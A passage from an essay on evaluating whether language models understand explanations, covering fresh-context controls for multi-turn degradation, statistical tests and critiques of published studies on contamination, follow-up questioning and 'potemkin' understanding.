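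Suppose the model fails 1% of these questions in fresh contexts and 5% in conversation. The 4-point difference is a general loss that can't come from poor understanding. If the model failed 10% in fresh contexts, the examiner should suspect the grading or the prompt's wording, and should not interpret the main results before finding the fault.

This check will usually understate the loss in a real interrogation, because the model makes few mistakes on mastered material and so has few wrong replies in its history to build on. The examiner can insert wrong replies, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals, and measure how often the model then fails the next question. Even so, the examiner should not subtract the loss on easy questions from the 18 points and attribute the rest to weak understanding, because the same conversation can lower scores more on harder probes.

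### Whether separate answers fit one account

A model that understands the tides should give consistent answers even when it can't see its earlier ones. The examiner can test this by asking each probe in a separate fresh context. The probes must not quote the explanation, because answers based on the same text would tend to agree even if the model didn't understand the tides.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a similar kind of agreement. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including screening for kidney disease. Some questions were about the probability that a patient had the disease, and others were about whether to order a test or accept a bet at given odds. The researchers used some of a model's answers to estimate a single degree of belief for each case, then used it to predict the other answers. The predictions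 ranked the cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models and were much less accurate for weaker ones.

Understanding an explanation takes more than one number to describe, and five probes are too few to fit such a statistical model. But the examiner can list possible accounts of the subject in advance and work out what each one predicts. For the tides, the list might look like this.

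| Account | Moon twice as far | Moon three times as far | Planet twice as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tides come from the difference in pull across the planet | 1/8 | 1/27 | Doubles |
| Tides come from the total pull | 1/4 | 1/9 | No change |
| The cube law, learned by heart | 1/8 | 1/27 | No prediction |

Suppose the model answers "one eighth", "one twenty-seventh" and "eight times as large" in separate contexts. Only the memorised law fits these answers. If it instead answers "one quarter", "one ninth" and "no change", it is wrong every time but consistently applies one idea. The model then has a misconception about tides rather than no working account of them.

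The examiner can make the test stricter by leaving out one answer, choosing the account that best fits the others, and using it to predict the missing answer. Wrong answers are the most informative, because if a model is usually right, anyone could predict most of its answers by always choosing the right one.

Agreement among a model's answers does not prove that its account is true. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one model cross-examined another to expose factual errors, and the examiner sometimes failed because the other model's false statements were consistent with each other. An examiner therefore has to compare the account with the facts as well as with the model's other answers.

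### What each result permits

A statistically insignificant result does not show that a conversation made no difference, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. In the work on output quality, Kaplan decided before the experiment how small a difference would still matter, and required the whole 90% interval to lie within that margin on either side of zero. With 300 probes, a margin of 5 percentage points would be reasonable. If the conversation had no effect, about 35 probes would still give different results by chance, and the interval would extend about 3.3 points on each side of the measured difference.

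| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Many failures in conversation, few in fresh contexts | The conversation caused most of the failures, so they are not evidence of shallow understanding |
| More failures in conversation, but also many in fresh contexts | The conversation caused the difference, and shallow understanding explains at most the failures in fresh contexts |
| Difference within the limit chosen in advance | The conversation had no effect large enough to matter, and the fresh-context rate is still only a ceiling |
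| Correcting earlier replies removes most of the difference | The model was building on its mistakes, and the linked failures should not count separately |
| A probe passes in some fresh runs and fails in others | The model is unreliable on this probe, and one failure says little about its understanding |
| Sound probes fail in nearly every fresh run, especially those furthest from textbook cases | Shallow understanding of that subject is likely |
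| Wrong answers in separate contexts all fit one account | The model has a consistent misconception |
| The trained reciter passes most probes | Passing these probes is weak evidence of understanding |
| Mastered questions often fail in fresh contexts | Something is wrong with the set-up, and the other results can't be interpreted yet |

### A version for a small budget

The full design requires 6,000 graded answers, from 300 probes in four conditions with five runs each. An examiner who can run only one control should choose the fresh context. That control won't show why the conversation did harm, but it will still separate the failures that depend on the conversation from those that don't.

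Keeping all 60 explanations and grading fewer probes for each is better than grading every probe for a few explanations. The examiner holds each conversation once, with all five probes, but grades only the answer to the last one. The kind of probe that comes last varies across conversations. The examiner then asks that probe once in a fresh context, with the explanation quoted. This leaves only 120 answers to grade, and the pairs are no longer grouped by explanation because each explanation contributes only one.

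Miller also gives a formula for the smallest difference that an experiment of a given size will detect 80% of the time. If the answers vary as much as in the full example, that difference is about 10 points for the full set of probes, run once in each condition, and 17 points for the small version. The small version would therefore be just large enough to detect an 18-point loss, but would probably miss a 5-point loss.

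Suppose 11 probes fail in both conditions, 13 only in conversation, 2 only in a fresh context and 34 in neither. The difference is again about 18 points, but the interval runs from 7 to 30. With so few disagreements, the usual form of McNemar's test is only a rough approximation, and Chandrahas's library switches to an exact version when there are fewer than 25. Here the exact version gives a probability of 0.007 that chance would produce an imbalance at least this large. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact version too cautious and recommend the mid-$p$ variant, which gives 0.004. Both values are well below the usual threshold of 0.05, but with eight disagreements split seven to one, the exact version would give 0.07 and mid-$p$ 0.04.

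The examiner should then check the wording of all 60 probes and ask the 13 that failed in fresh contexts four more times each, which adds only 52 answers. Repeating only those 13 will miss some probes that the model usually fails but happened to pass the first time. But any probe that the model always fails must be among the 13, so finding it doesn't require repeating the other 47.

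## What published tests show once the conversation is allowed for

Six published studies bear on whether language models understand what they explain, but none compares a model's answers to the same probes in a conversation and in fresh contexts. Handa and Azad made a similar comparison for questions that combine several facts, and Dutta and colleagues did so for simple factual questions, but neither team asked a model to explain anything. Each of the six studies therefore has to be judged by whatever comparison it does make.

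Four of the six tests involve several turns of questioning, so the conversation itself could account for some of their results. The other two have the model give an explanation and apply it separately, which rules out the conversation as a cause, but a model can still fail these tests for reasons other than shallow understanding.

### Models that had seen the answers

In their 2024 interrogations, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the questions and, in a separate role, to score each reply from 1 to 4 for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness. A dialogue lasted up to five rounds, but GPT-4 could end it early as scorer if a reply was empty, off topic or made up.

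The small model Yi 6B had a higher average accuracy than GPT-3.5 on the five benchmarks that supplied the opening questions (75.4% versus 72.1%), but a lower overall score (74.3 versus 92.1). Yu and colleagues suspected that Yi's training data had included benchmark questions. Yi may also have been worse at holding a five-round conversation, and the two explanations can't be separated using these scores.

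The researchers got better evidence from three models they trained themselves, all starting from Llama 2 7B and given the same chat training. Two were also trained on the test answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, at different stages of training.

| Score | No test answers | Test answers in chat format | Test answers before chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 52.8 | 69.8 | 76.8 |
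| Dialogue, overall | 66.3 | 56.1 | 51.2 |
| Dialogue, accuracy | 61.7 | 52.8 | 50.8 |
| Dialogue, relevance | 84.4 | 72.8 | 65.6 |
| Dialogue, conciseness | 70.6 | 57.7 | 49.0 |

This comparison partly controls for multi-turn degradation. The three models share a starting point and face the same kind of dialogue, so any general loss from five rounds of conversation should lower all three scores by about the same amount. That shared loss can't explain why the models that had seen the answers did worse than the one that had not.

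The control is only partial because the extra training may have made the models worse at conversation. Relevance and conciseness fell further than accuracy did, and memorising answers would not explain the loss of conciseness. Yu and colleagues also report that the two models tended to wander off topic and repeat incorrect claims.

Another of their experiments supports this suspicion. They trained the uncontaminated model on 80 example answers from MT-Bench, a general chat test. Its accuracy on the science questions stayed at about 52%, but its dialogue score fell from 62.6 to 57.5. Narrow extra training can therefore lower the dialogue score by about five points even when it includes none of the science answers. That is half of the ten-point gap for the model that saw the answers in chat format. (The uncontaminated model scored 66.3 in one comparison and 62.6 in the other, so differences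 of a few points are unreliable.)

Exposure to the answers raised the two models' benchmark accuracy by 17 and 24 points, but neither did better under questioning. Memorised answers evidently don't help much in this kind of interrogation. The experiment does not show how much of an ordinary model's low score comes from shallow understanding. The scores also depend on which model marks the answers. When Claude 3 Opus marked instead of GPT-4, the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 91.0 rather than 74.4, although the three models in that check stayed in the same order.

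Kim and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the conversation could hardly matter. They trained two open models, OLMoE and Zephyr 7B, on the test questions of the MATH benchmark and then had GPT-4o change the questions. For example, a recipe that had needed 1.5 cups of flour now needed $y$ cups, and the answer had to be in terms of $y$. After training on the test questions alone, OLMoE solved 84% of the original questions and 8% of the changed ones, while Zephyr solved 61% and 10%.

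The changed question opened the interview, so no earlier turn could have caused these failures. Faulty changes can't explain them either, because human reviewers accepted 89.5% of a sample of GPT-4o's changes. The failures are clear evidence of recitation, though in models the researchers had trained to recite. The training did help somewhat, since versions of OLMoE that had seen the test questions solved 8 to 15% of the changed ones, compared with 5 or 6% for versions that had not.

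The same method is much less informative about a model whose training history is unknown. GPT-4o's score fell 11 points, from 55.3% on the original questions to 44.4% on the changed ones. The share of faulty changes was about as large as this drop, and the interviewer also marked the working, which could lower the score further. The drop is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o had memorised the benchmark.

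### Scores that rise under questioning

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o interviewed six models, including itself. When a model answered a MATH problem wrongly, the interviewer gave it a hint and let it try again. Scores rose with each attempt. GPT-4o, for example, solved 44.4% of the problems at the first attempt, 56.6% by the second and 63.6% by the third.

These scores could not have fallen, because the model got another attempt only after a wrong answer. After the first hint, GPT-4o solved 22% of the problems it had failed, and after the second it solved 16% of those that remained. It would probably have solved some of these on a retry without a hint, as with any rerun of only the failures.

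The experiment included no new attempts without hints and no challenges to right answers, so the rise from 44.4% to 63.6% doesn't show that GPT-4o can learn from feedback or that the conversation did it no harm.

The interviewer also made mistakes. Reviewers accepted 93.8% of its follow-up questions but only 85.8% of its feedback. In the rejected feedback, the interviewer sometimes criticised correct work and sometimes treated the reference solution as the only acceptable method.

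If these errors had been independent, the share of interviews with no faulty feedback would have dropped by about 9% by the second turn and 18% by the third. Kim and colleagues found drops of only 1.6% and 4%, so the errors were concentrated in certain interviews. A longer interview with the same interviewer therefore doesn't average the errors out, and having a person check whole transcripts would be better.

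Their scores for follow-up questions should be read with similar care. GPT-4o answered 99% of follow-ups correctly on MATH problems it had solved and 17% on problems it had failed. But the interviewer asked about the reasoning behind the solution after a success and about the suspected error after a failure, so the two scores come from different kinds of questions. The 17% is also based on few questions. GPT-4o answered 93% of all follow-ups correctly, so only about 7% of them can have come after a failure.

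Scores also rose during questioning in a physics laboratory. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems*, built a team of language-model agents that ran experiments on light in optical fibres. One agent proposed explanations, and another could only ask questions about them. It asked what terms meant, whether the explanation fit the laws of optics and the limits of the equipment, how each step caused the next, and whether the explanation would hold under other conditions.

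Over seven rounds, the explanation's score for physical consistency rose from about 2 to above 4.5 on a five-point scale, and its scores for completeness and for separating established facts from conjecture rose similarly. Evidently, seven rounds of questioning don't necessarily make a model's explanations worse.

However, the scores rate an explanation that the agent had revised in response to the questions, not how well it answered new probes. A high completeness score required the explanation to connect the lighting, the passage of light through the fibre, the object, the collection of light and the detector. A questioner can raise this score by asking about a missing part.

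One of the published dialogues shows how this can happen. The agent had assumed that a sharper focus and a denser scan must give a better measurement. The questioner asked whether this accounted for how much light the instrument collected, how the object scattered it, how the detector responded and how far neighbouring measurements overlapped. The agent's revised explanation included all four factors. The questioner had supplied most of the content for that explanation without stating a conclusion. Challen and Zilles had the same worry about crediting students with their interviewer's ideas.

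A conversation does not change a model's training, so the questions can't have taught this one anything lasting. They either drew out what the model could already work out or gave it the missing pieces. Zeng and colleagues partly controlled for this by using the same prompts to test the agent alone, with an ordinary reviewer, with a critic that could also make corrections, and with the questioner. The agent did best with the questioner on physical consistency, the validity of experimental plans, planning efficiency and the final task.

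Plan validity and task performance are the most useful of these measures for judging understanding, because planning a valid experiment requires applying the explanation. The comparison suggests that questions helped more than general criticism did. But a human scientist supervised the agents, and it is unclear from the main text who did the scoring or whether they knew which version they were scoring. To test understanding, an examiner would also need new probes about the instrument that neither the questions nor the revised explanation had covered.

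### Patients' follow-up questions

Scores fall in *ThReadMed-QA*, which uses 238 conversations between patients and doctors on a Reddit forum. Each model answered the patient's questions in order, with its own earlier replies in the history. GPT-5's scores fell over the first three questions and then levelled off, averaging 61.4 out of 100 on questions four to six, although fewer conversations lasted that long.

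A third possible cause, besides harder questions and the conversation itself, is that the patients had written their follow-ups in response to a doctor, but the models received them after giving their own replies. A question about the test the doctor had just recommended may confuse a model that recommended something else.

The researchers tried to separate some of these causes by replacing the model's earlier replies with the doctors' real ones.

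| Model | First question | Third question, model's own earlier replies | Third question, doctors' earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

Three of the five models did worse with the doctors' replies, even though those replies were more accurate and fitted the patients' follow-ups. Claude Haiku improved slightly, and Gemini's change was not statistically significant.

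*ThReadMed-QA* concludes that scores fall mainly because the follow-up questions are harder. It attributes 156% of GPT-5's drop to difficulty, because the model lost 25.2 points with the doctors' replies and only 16.2 with its own. This calculation counts all of the loss that remained with the doctors' replies as difficulty, including any effect of the conversation's length and any harm done by the replacement itself.

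Putting the doctors' answers in the history could easily have lowered the model's scores. Those answers averaged 62 words, while GPT-5's averaged 386. A model with short replies in its history may write a short one too and leave out a warning, and GPT-4o, the marker, gave full marks only if the reply matched the doctor's advice, urgency and warnings. Difficulty may still be the main cause, but to show this the researchers would have needed to rewrite the third questions to be self-contained and ask them in fresh contexts.

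Besides medical understanding, the scores also measure whether the model chose to give the same advice as the doctor. Some patients wrote little more than thanks, and the doctor replied with further safety advice. The model had to volunteer that advice to score well, though a physician who knew the subject perfectly might have said something else.

After a completely wrong answer, GPT-5 got the next question completely wrong 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% after a fully correct one. The researchers call this error propagation, but a difficult case can produce several wrong answers without any of them causing the next. The experiment with the doctors' replies is better evidence because it removed the model's mistakes from the conversation history. GPT-5's score fell, so its mistakes probably did not cause most of its loss. Claude Haiku's small gain is consistent with some harm from its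 earlier replies.

*ThReadMed-QA* gives a good reason not to judge a medical assistant only by its answers to first questions. It can't show how much a model understands, or how much of that understanding a conversation hides. It cites a 2026 study by Stanwyck and colleagues that may help with the latter. They used a factorial design, which varies several conditions independently, to measure how earlier conversation biases a model's answers.

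### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Long conversations matter much less in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025). They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the Shakespearean sonnet, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted a concept, produce their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit.

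Their argument starts from how exams work for people. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$ that marks each piece as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of texts for which

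$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

A short exam can test whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write every haiku wrongly. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, a model may answer every item in the exam $S$ correctly and still misunderstand the concept ($f\neq f^*$). Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

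The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is the share of questions about those correctly defined concepts that the models got wrong.

| Model | Judging examples (doubled) | Producing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .49 | .23 | .29 |
| GPT-4o | .53 | .38 | .35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .47 | .39 | .52 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | .66 | .62 | .52 |
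| All seven models | .55 | .40 | .40 |

The figures for judging examples are twice the actual error rates. Guessing gives the right answer half of the time, so the researchers doubled the rates to make 1 equal to chance. The models misjudged about 28% of the examples. The other two columns are ordinary error rates. Each model produced only one example per concept, so small differences between models in the column for producing examples mean little.

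The paper describes the definitions and the other tasks as separate prompts, but it doesn't explicitly say that each began in a fresh context. Even if they had shared a conversation, it would have been short, and the correct definition in its history should have helped. Multi-turn degradation is therefore not a plausible explanation for error rates this large.

In a further experiment, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own output. The researchers do state that they used a separate query for the judgement. It contradicted the original intention in about 11% of cases overall, but in 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini. They conclude that the models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept.

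A contradiction can also arise because producing something is harder than recognising it. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to write one, and then recognises that its words don't rhyme. That last step suggests it had the concept of rhyme. Language models process text as tokens rather than sounds, so rhyming may involve an auxiliary factor of the kind Millière and Rathkopf describe. This explanation would not apply to game theory, where sound is irrelevant.

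### Objections to the separate tests

Mancoridis and colleagues discuss two objections to their benchmark. One is that a definition alone is not enough to count as a keystone. A student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it, so an examiner would also want to see a few worked applications. They therefore simulated stricter exams, in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly, and then checked whether it could answer ten further questions. The stricter exams improved the results only modestly.

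Ten further questions is a demanding standard if all ten must be right, because a model that gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, will pass only 35% of the time. The simulation shows that passing a slightly longer exam doesn't make a model reliable, but gives weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept.

The other objection is that people might fail the same tasks. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. Each example is persuasive, but the examples don't show how often people would fail the tasks. Some of the material was probably also hard to label. For the psychological biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts may disagree about which biases a post shows.

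A fair comparison would give people the same definitions and tasks and report how often they err after defining a concept correctly. If their error rate were 5%, most of the models' failures would need an explanation other than ordinary slips. The models would look nearly as accurate as people at judging examples if people got 25% of those judgements wrong. The formal definition of potemkin understanding does not allow for slips, because one wrong judgement makes $f\neq f^*$, so a person who understands sonnets but misreads one would also fail.

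The researchers also devised an automatic test that needs no human labels. After a model answers a benchmark question correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and marks the answers in new prompts. It also has to write slightly wrong answers and mark those, so that it can't succeed by approving everything. The average potemkin rate was .62, which the researchers call a lower bound. But this rate is doubled too, so the marking differed from what was expected in about 31% of cases.

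Calling this a lower bound assumes that every disagreement shows a misunderstanding of the concept. In the published example, Claude correctly answers that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marks that answer as wrong. The paper would count the wrong mark as a misunderstanding, which may be right, but it could also be a slip in counting generations. Only repeated runs would show which. The test would also count a correct mark as an error if the model was asked for a wrong answer and wrote a right one.

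*Explain-Query-Test* separates explanation from application more explicitly. Five models from 2024 each explained 280 topics, wrote five multiple-choice questions from each explanation and reworded every question three times. They then answered all the versions without seeing the explanation. They were less accurate than on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark that supplied the topics. The questions were self-contained, so the models could not have made these mistakes by losing track of a conversation.

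The paper attributes the gap to limits in what the models know and how they reason. But its analysis allows for two other causes, a faulty explanation and a badly written question. The model also writes the answer key, so a right answer counts as wrong if the key is mistaken. And MMLU-Pro may differ in difficulty from the exam it is compared with.

The questions can also have several right options. In the published example, the model has to pick the five correct statements about graph theory from a list of ten. If a question counts only when the whole set is right, a model that judges each statement correctly 95% of the time will get about 60% of such questions right, so a modest error rate would look like a large gap in understanding. The example also mostly tests whether the model recognises statements about the topic, and doesn't require applying it in a new way.

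The reworded questions provide more useful evidence. For each group of four versions, the paper computes a consistency score of

$$1-\frac{\text{number of different answers}-1}{4}.$$

The average scores run from .85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to .97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The paper says the score is 0 if all the answers differ, but with four versions it is .25.) Gemini's average corresponds to 1.6 different answers across four versions of a question, compared with about 1.1 for Claude. Wording can therefore change an answer even with no conversation, so an examiner should test several wordings of an important probe before calling a failure residual.

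Adding a condition in which the model answers with its explanation in view would make faulty questions easy to detect. If the model still disagrees with the answer key, the question or the key is probably wrong. If it answers correctly only with the explanation in view, it can apply the explanation but couldn't recall the relevant part unaided.

These error rates may not hold for current models. The models in both tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best models that Kelly and colleagues tested in 2026 made few mistakes on a single try. Repeating Mancoridis and colleagues' test on a newer model requires new examples. They chose recent poems partly to ensure that the original seven models had not seen them in training, but they have since published their data, so a newer model may have seen both the poems and the labels. *Explain-Query-Test* produces new questions for every model,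 but someone still has to check the answer keys.
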